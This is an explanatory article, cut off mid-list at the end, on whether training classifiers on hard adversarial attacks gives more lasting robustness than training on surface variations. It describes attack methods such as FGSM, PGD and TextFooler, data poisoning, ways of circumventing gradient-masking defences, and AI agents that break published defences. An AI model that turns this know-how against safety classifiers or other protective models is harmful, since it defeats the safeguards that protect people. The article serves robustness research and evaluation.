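# Does training a classifier on harder attacks make its robustness last longer than training on surface-level variations?

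## The two ways of retraining and the terms of the comparison

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It may sort photographs by the animal in them, film reviews into positive and negative, or files into harmless and malicious. Developers train it on examples with known labels, adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) until its answers mostly match those labels. People who profit from a classifier's mistakes have long looked for inputs that cause them, and spammers were already evading filters in the early 2000s. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, the kind of model behind most current classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this practice an evasion attack. It defines an adversarial example as an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it even though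 its correct label has not changed.

Developers usually repair a classifier that fails under attack by training it further. They can train it on inputs that a strong attack found by searching for this particular model's mistakes, or on variations of ordinary inputs, such as typos, noise and random crops, which are easy to produce without looking at the model. Either method often restores accuracy on the attacked inputs the developer already has. It is much less clear whether both protect equally well against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the answer depends partly on exactly what the developer did.

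### Two examples, and the limits on an attacker

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known image example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

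*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks on English-language text classifiers. One classifier rated the review "the acting is amateurish" negative with 63.7% confidence. When an attack misspelled the last word as "amateirish", the classifier rated the review positive with 82.1% confidence. Another attack replaced the word with "enthusiastic" and also got a positive rating, but that rating was correct because the change had made the review positive.

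Any study of attacks has to limit what the attacker can do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the limit as a set *S* of allowed changes. In most of its image experiments, *S* contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount ε.

Text has no such measure, so *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) approximates the limit with filters. The paper introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see how far the model's confidence drops, then tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each of the most influential words. It discards any that have a different part of speech or that push a computed similarity between the old and new sentences below a threshold. TextFooler is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's outputs,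 whereas a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. With an average of 166 queries per review, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

The filters still let through some attacks that change a text's meaning or correct label. When Asthana and colleagues showed attacked texts to crowd workers, the original label still held for about 81% of the abusive comments but only about half of the sentiment texts. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) judged that between 96% and 99% of the word-swap attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. A change in meaning doesn't always change the correct label, but when it does, the classifier made no mistake, and retraining it on the old label teaches it a wrong answer.

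### How an attack searches

Most attacks on images work with the loss, a number *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) that is large when a model with parameters θ gives input *x* an answer far from the label *y*. Training changes θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes *x* to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to *x* shows, for every pixel, whether a small increase or a small decrease would do that. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this information once:

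$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This version is untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted version, which replaces *y* with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step so that the loss for that label falls.

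One tiny step can do a lot of damage because the changes to the inputs add up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε*mn*. An image has many inputs, so this shift can be large even when ε is small. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because the changes it causes in the output cancel out on average.

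Still, FGSM is a crude search. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, its design favours speed over finding the best possible change. The gradient describes the loss near *x*, and a full step of ε may land where that description no longer holds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

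Here *x*<sup>k</sup> is the altered image after *k* steps, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point within the limit. For training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Without the projection, seven such steps could move a pixel well past the limit.

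They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs. The conjecture covers only attacks within the same *S*, not other kinds of changes.

### Renewed examples, a fixed batch, or no attack at all

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

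$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause on one input *x* by choosing a change δ from the allowed set *S*. 𝔼 averages this loss over the data 𝒟, and the developer looks for the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the training program attacks a few images using the current parameters, updates the parameters on the results, and repeats. If the largest loss were close to zero for every input, no change in *S* could fool the model. FGSM and PGD only approximate the inner maximum, PGD more closely.

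Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and FGSM-altered images equal weight, and they also kept generating new altered images during training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. This early result strongly favours search over simple variation, but the networks were tested on the same attack that was used in the FGSM training.

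Adversarial retraining is a shorter process. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as running an attack once over the training data, adding the resulting adversarial examples to the original data, and training again on the enlarged set. The developer does not attack the new model during this training. The paper also describes an intermediate method, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model first on ordinary data and then only on adversarial examples.

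Retraining on a single batch is appealing largely because it takes less computation. Adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training on average, and some attacks are too slow to run inside a training loop. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45.3 seconds per example with AIMED, an attack that modifies actual malware files, and 0.002 seconds with PGD, which they ran on the numbers that describe a file. Ten thousand AIMED examples would therefore take more than five days.

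A network also learns something different from a fixed batch of attacks than from one that is renewed. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) showed an extreme case in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They altered every CIFAR-10 training image once, using PGD against an already trained model, kept the correct labels, and trained a new network on the altered images alone. The network reached 99.99% accuracy on those images but only 6.25% on clean test images, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned the particular perturbations. Training on images with random noise instead gave 90.52% on the same test. In adversarial training the perturbations keep changing, so a network can keep its loss low only by correctly classifying all the slightly altered versions of each image.

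Ordinary adversarial retraining keeps the clean images in the training set, which avoids most of this harm. When half the images were clean, Fowl and colleagues measured 92.20% accuracy on clean test images, against 92.48% for training on the clean half alone. Adding the altered images did little damage to accuracy on clean images, but did not improve it.

In surface-level augmentation, the developer changes training inputs without running an attack, using rules that do not depend on the model's weaknesses. These rules usually imitate variations expected in ordinary use, such as an object slightly off-centre. The distinction between the two methods is not perfectly sharp, because some developers make fuzzed variants, which are inputs with many small random edits, and keep only those that cause an error. This reintroduces a little search.

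### Measuring the repair

Studies start from different accuracies, so it helps to express a repair as a share of the damage:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after retraining} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}$$

"Accuracy after retraining" means the retrained model's accuracy on attacked inputs. The other two figures are the original model's accuracy on clean inputs and on attacked inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of clean inputs and 30% of attacked inputs right, and retraining raises the second figure to 75%. The attack lowered accuracy by 60 points and retraining regained 45, so recovery is 45/60, or 75%.

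This figure does not reflect any loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which NIST lists among the drawbacks of adversarial training. It also does not show where the attacked inputs came from, which matters because results on a test set that is not remade after retraining can be misleading.

### What "harder" can mean

Training on harder attacks can mean changing any of four things. Researchers can search more for inputs that fool the model, for example by taking twenty gradient steps instead of one. They can make the edits more realistic, meaning closer to those real attackers make. A malware author needs a file that still works, while PGD may produce a list of numbers that matches no possible file. Researchers can also generate new examples as the model changes, or use a wider variety of attacks, mixing misspellings with synonym swaps and invisible characters.

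Increasing one of the four can reduce another. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that attacks on real objects such as malware files generally cannot use the model's gradients, because there is no reliable way to turn a desired change in the model's numerical inputs into a change in the file. These attacks are more realistic, but they lack the most efficient guide for their search. The experiments on durability vary the four in different combinations, so a finding that more search helped is not yet evidence that more variety would help.

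### Why a model may recover by learning the attack's marks

An attack leaves a pattern in the input, and a model can learn that pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential account of why these patterns work so well. The paper defines a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from the input. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning 𝔼[*y*·*f*(*x*)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero under the worst allowed change to each input. The paper argues that many features are useful but not robustly useful. They predict well on ordinary data, but people cannot see them and a tiny perturbation reverses them.

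Their main experiment used wrong labels. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images until a standard classifier assigned them to another class, then relabelled them with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images. On clean, correctly labelled test images, it scored 63.3% when they had picked the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they had changed each class to one fixed other class. Guessing would give 10%. Almost nothing but the perturbations could have taught the network what real cats look like, so the perturbations must have contained predictive information. This is consistent with what Fowl and colleagues found when they trained a network on perturbed images with their original labels, for example dogs with cat-like perturbations labelled "dog". It scored 6.25% on clean images, but accuracy rose to 75.69% when they switched to the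 wrong labels, such as "cat" for those dogs.

This suggests that a model could take a shortcut in retraining. If an attack leaves a regular mark, the model can learn which label goes with the mark and stay just as sensitive to small changes in general. The marks do seem regular enough to learn. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports that a program could identify the attack behind an image perturbation. Its accuracy was nearly 100% when given the exact perturbation and 84.49% when given an estimate of it. In text, Asthana and colleagues could distinguish attacked from untouched inputs 91.7% of the time and identify which of twelve attacks had been used 66.7% of the time.

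In their abuse data, they attacked only toxic comments, since few people want a harmless comment flagged. A classifier retrained on such data could score well by using the shortcut of treating odd spelling as a sign of toxicity, but it would be no more robust against an attacker who spells correctly. This is only a possibility, because detecting attacks with a purpose-built detector is a different task from working out what a retrained classifier has learned.

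Researchers disagree about how much the fragile features explain. Ilyas and colleagues themselves say that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are truly useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. In the newest test, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) found two kinds of adversarial example. They checked whether a perturbation that fools one network also affects four copies trained in the same way from different random starts. If it does, it probably exploits predictive features of the data; if not, they call it a bug. Small perturbations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited features.

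Crawford and colleagues then applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to the attacked images, using the same transformations as in the network's training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples built to fool only one network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. On this evidence, surface-level variation disrupts the bugs but leaves the feature-based examples nearly intact. Adversarially trained networks also resisted bugs well, but their robustness broke down once the perturbations were large enough to alter the predictive features themselves.

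## What equal accuracy on a fixed test set shows

Suppose attackers have learned to fool a company's classifier, and the company retrains it in two ways. It trains model A on adversarial examples from a strong attack, and model B on typos, noise and other surface-level variations. It then tests both models on the same 1,000 attacked inputs. Its staff made these inputs earlier by attacking the old classifier, and kept them out of both training sets. Each model labels 950 of them correctly. This result shows that the models are equally accurate on these inputs, but not that model B's cheaper training protects as well against new attacks.

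Some of the uncertainty is sampling error. If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample of such attacks, the standard error of a score of 95% is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 points, so the margin of error is about ±1.4 points. A larger test set would shrink the margin, but it would still consist of attacks on a different model.

### An average over old attacks and a worst case over new ones

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be a clean input with label *y<sub>i</sub>*, and let *x'<sub>i</sub>* be the altered version that the staff made against the old classifier. The score of a retrained model *f* on *n* such inputs is

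$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) = y_i\big]$$

where **1**[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy on the same items, for an attacker who may make any change δ in the allowed set *S*, is

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

The minimum is 1 only if *f* labels every allowed version of the input correctly. If *x'<sub>i</sub>* is one of the allowed versions, the minimum can't be larger than the result on *x'<sub>i</sub>*. Averaging over all the items, robust accuracy can't be larger than the score. Both models scored 95%, so their robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 95%, and it could be very different for A and B.

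The bound is reliable only if the staff stayed within the attacker's limits and kept the labels correct. If an alteration changed the correct label and the staff didn't update it, the test counts a right answer as an error, and the score may be too low to serve as a bound. The bound also applies only to the items in the set. If the staff kept only the attacks that fooled the old classifier, the set contains none of the inputs the old classifier always got right, and the new models may have become weaker on those.

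*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) illustrates the difference between average and worst-case performance with a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may well succeed. A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change causes a failure. Such proofs exist for some networks, but in 2019 they often covered far smaller changes than the best unproven defences seemed to withstand.

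### How the failures are spread

The score also doesn't measure how robust a model is when an attacker can try more than once. Suppose the attacker makes 20 altered versions of each input and wins if the model gets any of them wrong. If a model gets every version of 5% of inputs wrong and every version of the others right, the attacker wins on 5% of inputs, however many tries there are. If instead every version of every input has an independent 5% chance of fooling the model, the attacker wins on 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64% of inputs, and 100 tries would raise this to more than 99%. Both models would score about 95% on a test with one version of each input.

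Real models usually fall somewhere between the two, because altered versions of the same input tend to succeed or fail together. But an attacker could still exceed 64%, because these tries are made without feedback, while an attack such as PGD uses the result of each step to choose the next.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier close to the independent case. It drew random numbers each time it labelled an image, and it mislabelled even unaltered test images with a probability of 5% to 10%. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. At those rates, 20 submissions would produce at least one mistake between 64% and 88% of the time. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, so an attacker has to vary the input.

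### Different errors behind the same total

The company can learn more from its existing test set by comparing the two models input by input. Suppose the set contains 900 misspelled texts and 100 texts with synonym swaps, and the correct answers break down like this:

| | Misspellings (900) | Synonym swaps (100) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Model B | 855 | 95 | 950 |

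If attackers switch entirely to synonym swaps, A's accuracy will be about 50% and B's about 95%. The equal totals don't show this difference because the test set contains few synonym swaps.

Suppose the five synonym swaps that B gets wrong are among the 50 that A gets wrong. The models then disagree on 90 inputs, 45 that only A gets wrong and 45 that only B gets wrong. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, compares those two numbers and would show no difference. The company has to look at the 90 inputs themselves to see how the models differ. If there were no disagreements, that would be better evidence that A and B behave alike, though still only on the kinds of attack in the set.

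### What the equality does establish

If neither model trained on the test inputs, equal scores show that both learned to handle the tested pattern. In ordinary software, developers check a repair by rerunning the inputs that exposed the bug. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that this check is likely to be misleading for a model retrained on those inputs, because it may have memorised the right answers, and calls for a separate validation set. Test inputs made from the same originals as the training examples can also inflate the score.

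A and B are also about equally good against attackers who only replay old attacks. This has some value if most attackers copy known attacks. But Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum, which gives no reason to expect resistance to later attacks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, show how large the difference can be. They rebuilt a defence that closely resembles adversarial retraining. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier once to make a batch of adversarial examples, gave these a new eleventh label meaning "adversarial", and trained a new classifier on the enlarged set. They then attacked the old classifier again, using test images that neither classifier had trained on. The new classifier flagged 98.5% of these attacks and gave the correct digit for half of the rest. It also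 caught targeted attacks when it had trained only on untargeted ones.

The new classifier's near-perfect score on old attacks came with almost no gain in robustness. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack against it, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the classifier's parameters secret didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on different data and attacked it instead. 98% of those attacks also fooled the defended model, though they needed larger changes to the image.

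Two models can also score about the same on a weak attack and very differently on a strong one. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways, adding PGD examples each time. One version used the ordinary training images, and another used some images selected for neuron coverage, a measure of how many of the network's internal units they activate. Against FGSM, the one-step attack, the two versions scored 68.9% and 67.9%.

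Ghamizi and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that each search has run long enough, and the variety of its attacks. Against AutoAttack, the first version scored 36.6% and the second 23.8%. With 1,000 test images, the one-point difference on FGSM is well within sampling error, but the 13-point difference on AutoAttack is not. A third version, which added colour and geometric changes to the images, scored 82.1% on FGSM, 13 points more than the first, but its 33.1% on AutoAttack was no higher than the first version's score.

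### Defences that passed their tests and then failed

Defences have repeatedly done well in their designers' tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, including the one with the eleventh label, and defeated them all. Six did much worse than their designers had believed even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

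One detector had learned to spot the faint marks that typical attacks left on the blank borders of MNIST digits. It therefore worked on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could get past it by avoiding the kinds of change it detected.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, all claimed to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes the gradient useless for guiding an attack, so a method like PGD fails even though nearby inputs still fool the model. The paper's attacks overcame six of these seven defences completely and one partially.

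A defence can obfuscate gradients in three ways, and Athalye and colleagues used a different method against each. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real defence to get its output but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences make random choices, so the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. The third kind uses such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

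They could not reduce the claims of two defences, both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other was a variant with much weaker claims. This is evidence for training against a strong attack, but another of the nine defences shows how much the benefit depends on the attack.

That defence, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged but sometimes flips a digit, so a gradient search has nothing to follow. The designers built an attack for these rows, trained the model against it, and measured 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden flips with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% from adversarial training without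 the encoding. The designers had trained on new examples throughout, but their attack was too weak to find the model's real mistakes.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be obfuscating gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fails.
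- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

The first sign appears in the results of Ghamizi and colleagues. Their first version scored 68.9% against FGSM but 85.0% against PGD. A many-step search should succeed at least as often as a single step, so the PGD search probably failed. The version's score of 36.6% against AutoAttack also suggests this. However, a defence can be weak without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* against treating the list as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network.

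Researchers also sometimes miss signs that an evaluation is flawed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, a defence whose designers reported higher accuracy after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. They had not tried any adaptive attack, and correcting one line of code broke the defence.

By 2020 nearly all designers of new defences were trying adaptive attacks on them, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only well-known techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

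One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse, apparently because the attack used in training could no longer find effective adversarial examples.

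ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, is more relevant to training on surface-level variations. It deletes random pixels, fills in the gaps, and trains a classifier on the results. The version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same network. But when Tramèr and colleagues took the classifier from the version without adversarial training and attacked it without the pixel deletion, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary classifier would have dropped to about zero. Training on random alterations had apparently made this classifier a little more robust, although they left open whether a stronger attack would remove that robustness.

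These counts don't show what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers chose which ones to examine. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, looked for defences that each illustrated a different idea. None of the three papers was designed to compare retraining on harder attacks with retraining on surface-level variations. They do show that a good score against old or weak attacks doesn't reliably predict how a model will do against an attacker who studies it, and that even experienced designers can overestimate their own defences.

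### A test that could separate the two models

To find out whether A's robustness will last longer than B's, the company should attack each model separately. AutoAttack is a reasonable start for images, but the company should also give someone full access to each model and time to design an attack for it. Attackers should put equal effort into both models, or the one attacked with less effort will look stronger.

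The company also has to check that the attacks work. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the search was too short. They also recommend running at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, in case the gradients are misleading.

Designing such attacks has traditionally required experts. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but AI agents have since begun to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in real code. AI agents have become much better at programming since these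 results were published in March 2025, so adaptive testing probably takes less work now.

The company should also keep some attack families out of training and design altogether. If A was trained on synonym swaps, testing it on more synonym swaps shows little about how it handles invisible characters. The held-out attacks need to be substantially different. The Basic Iterative Method, for example, is almost the same as PGD without the random starting point, so using both adds little. If the company retrains a model on its failures against a held-out family, that family is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one.

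Results from several attacks need careful combining. If two attacks each fool a model on 10% of inputs, the average accuracy is 90%, but if those are different inputs, an attacker who can use both wins on 20%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as safe only if every attack fails on it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

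Here 𝒜 is the set of attacks, and *a*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the input *x<sub>i</sub>* after attack *a* alters it. This is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is usually much tighter than the score on old attacks.

Plotting attack success against the attacker's effort is more informative than reporting a single number. Effort can mean the number of steps, queries or fresh starts. In the example with 20 tries, the plot would stay flat at 5% for one model and climb to 64% for the other. Tramèr and colleagues found that accuracy fell in a similar way when they strengthened the attack on a group of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to differ from one another. The designers had used ten steps for most of their gradient attacks and reported 48% accuracy. Larger steps reduced this to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 then reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Adding more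 steps made no further difference, but 10% still overstated the classifiers' robustness. Three repetitions of the attack reduced accuracy to 7%, a different kind of attack reduced it to 5%, and repetitions of that one reduced it to zero.

A second plot should show the attack success rate against the size of the allowed change. With no limit on size, any working attack should eventually succeed every time. To judge durability, the company would want to know whether A's curves stay below B's over the whole range of effort and size that real attackers might reach.

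For a fair comparison, the company should also start A and B from the same old classifier, give them the same number of training passes, and tune them equally carefully. It is harder to decide what counts as the same amount of training data. The company could give both models the same number of altered inputs or spend the same computing time on each. The choice matters a great deal when one attack is slow. By the timings of Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD makes more than 20,000 examples in the time that the malware attack AIMED needs for one. Matching the number of inputs shows which examples are more useful, while matching the time shows which method makes better use of computing time.

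Finally, the company needs a third model that trains for just as long on additional unaltered data, or on the original data if there is no more. Otherwise it can't tell how much of an improvement came from more training alone. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 30 software engineering papers on testing neural networks. Of the nine that retrained a model, seven lacked this comparison.

Their own experiment shows how much extra training alone can raise accuracy. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scored 57.5% on images with common corruptions, such as changes in brightness. More training with PGD examples in place of half the original images raised its accuracy to 73.9%, but more training on the original images alone raised it to 70.4%, which accounts for 12.9 of the 16.4 points. Against AutoAttack, more training on the original images raised accuracy only from 0% to 2.2%, and training with the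 PGD examples raised it only to 3.1%.

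## Images: training on one-step and many-step attacks

The effect of attack strength is easiest to isolate in image classifiers. Researchers can train copies of one network on the same photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes, and vary only how thoroughly the attack searches, for example by using one-step FGSM or many-step PGD. If harder attacks make robustness last longer, a network trained on one-step attacks should fail against many-step attacks, and a network trained on many-step attacks should withstand both.

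### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They replaced half the images in every batch with attacked versions made against the network's current parameters. The attack took one step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. They varied ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, from image to image, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, because networks trained with one fixed limit became robust only to changes of that size.

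With ε at 8, an ordinary network classified 27.2% of the one-step attacks correctly and the adversarially trained network 74.5%, a recovery of 92%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than a percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues then replaced the single step towards the least likely label with about ten smaller ones, keeping the same ε. The ordinary network classified 1.8% of these images correctly and the trained network 3.0%, a recovery of about 2%. Against a repeated version of FGSM, the trained network scored 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%.

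Testing the network on a held-out attack might not have exposed the weakness. The network also resisted other one-step attacks, including FGSM, which it had never seen in training. A developer who tested it on several of those would have had good reason to think its robustness was general.

In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise, as a control for surface-level variation. For one network, the noise moved each pixel by the full ε, as FGSM does, but in a random direction. Against FGSM with ε at 8, the noise-trained networks scored 35.0% and 34.4%, slightly below the 37.9% of a network with no such training. A network trained on the least-likely-label attack scored 76.2%. Training on even a weak search was therefore far more useful than training on noise, at least against other weak searches.

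One-step training may still give some protection against an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the model and has to attack a substitute instead, because the attacks it failed to stop were the ones that transferred worst between models. With ε at 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one ordinary Inception v3 also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 13% for the repeated least-likely-label attack.

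### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM and tested it with the same attack. It correctly classified 88.7% of attacked images at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of clean images. An attack should lower accuracy, so they looked for an error in the method and found what they called label leaking.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to an image depends on that label. Because FGSM takes a single step from the clean image, this dependence is simple enough for a network to learn, and the network can then infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not.

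The effect disappeared with an attack that doesn't need the correct label. A network trained and tested on the least-likely-label attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. It also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. The paper recommends that anyone testing a network give the attack the network's own predicted label instead of the true one.

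Label leaking shows that a model can recover by learning the marks an attack leaves. But it can't be the whole reason one-step training fails, because the ImageNet network that classified only 3.0% of the many-step attacks correctly had trained on an attack that doesn't use the correct label.

### The same comparison on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with ε = 8 throughout. They also randomly cropped and flipped the training images, so even the ordinary network was trained with some surface-level augmentation.

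| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

If tested only on FGSM images, the FGSM-trained network would have looked far better than the PGD-trained one. Against PGD, it classified no images correctly, which is worse than the ordinary network. Its higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones is another sign of label leaking. The PGD-trained network made many more mistakes on FGSM images than the FGSM-trained one, but kept most of its accuracy against PGD's harder search.

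The network trained against seven steps of PGD was less accurate against a longer search, scoring 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing it on attacks made against an ordinarily trained copy overstated its robustness. It classified 86.0% of those seven-step PGD examples correctly, 36 points more than when Mądry and colleagues attacked it directly with seven steps.

Training on hard attacks also needs a large enough network. On MNIST, the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. This may help to explain why Kurakin and colleagues had earlier gained no robustness from training on many-step attacks on ImageNet. They suspected that the task required a much larger model.

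### Catastrophic overfitting

During FGSM training, a network often becomes robust to PGD and then loses that robustness almost at once, which the final scores don't show. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy against many-step attacks usually falls to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training images), while accuracy against FGSM rises quickly.

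In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and an ε of 8. In three runs of up to 100 epochs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every few dozen batches, with nearly 400 batches to an epoch. The collapse unfolded as follows:

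1. At first, FGSM and PGD changed the images in similar directions. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.8.
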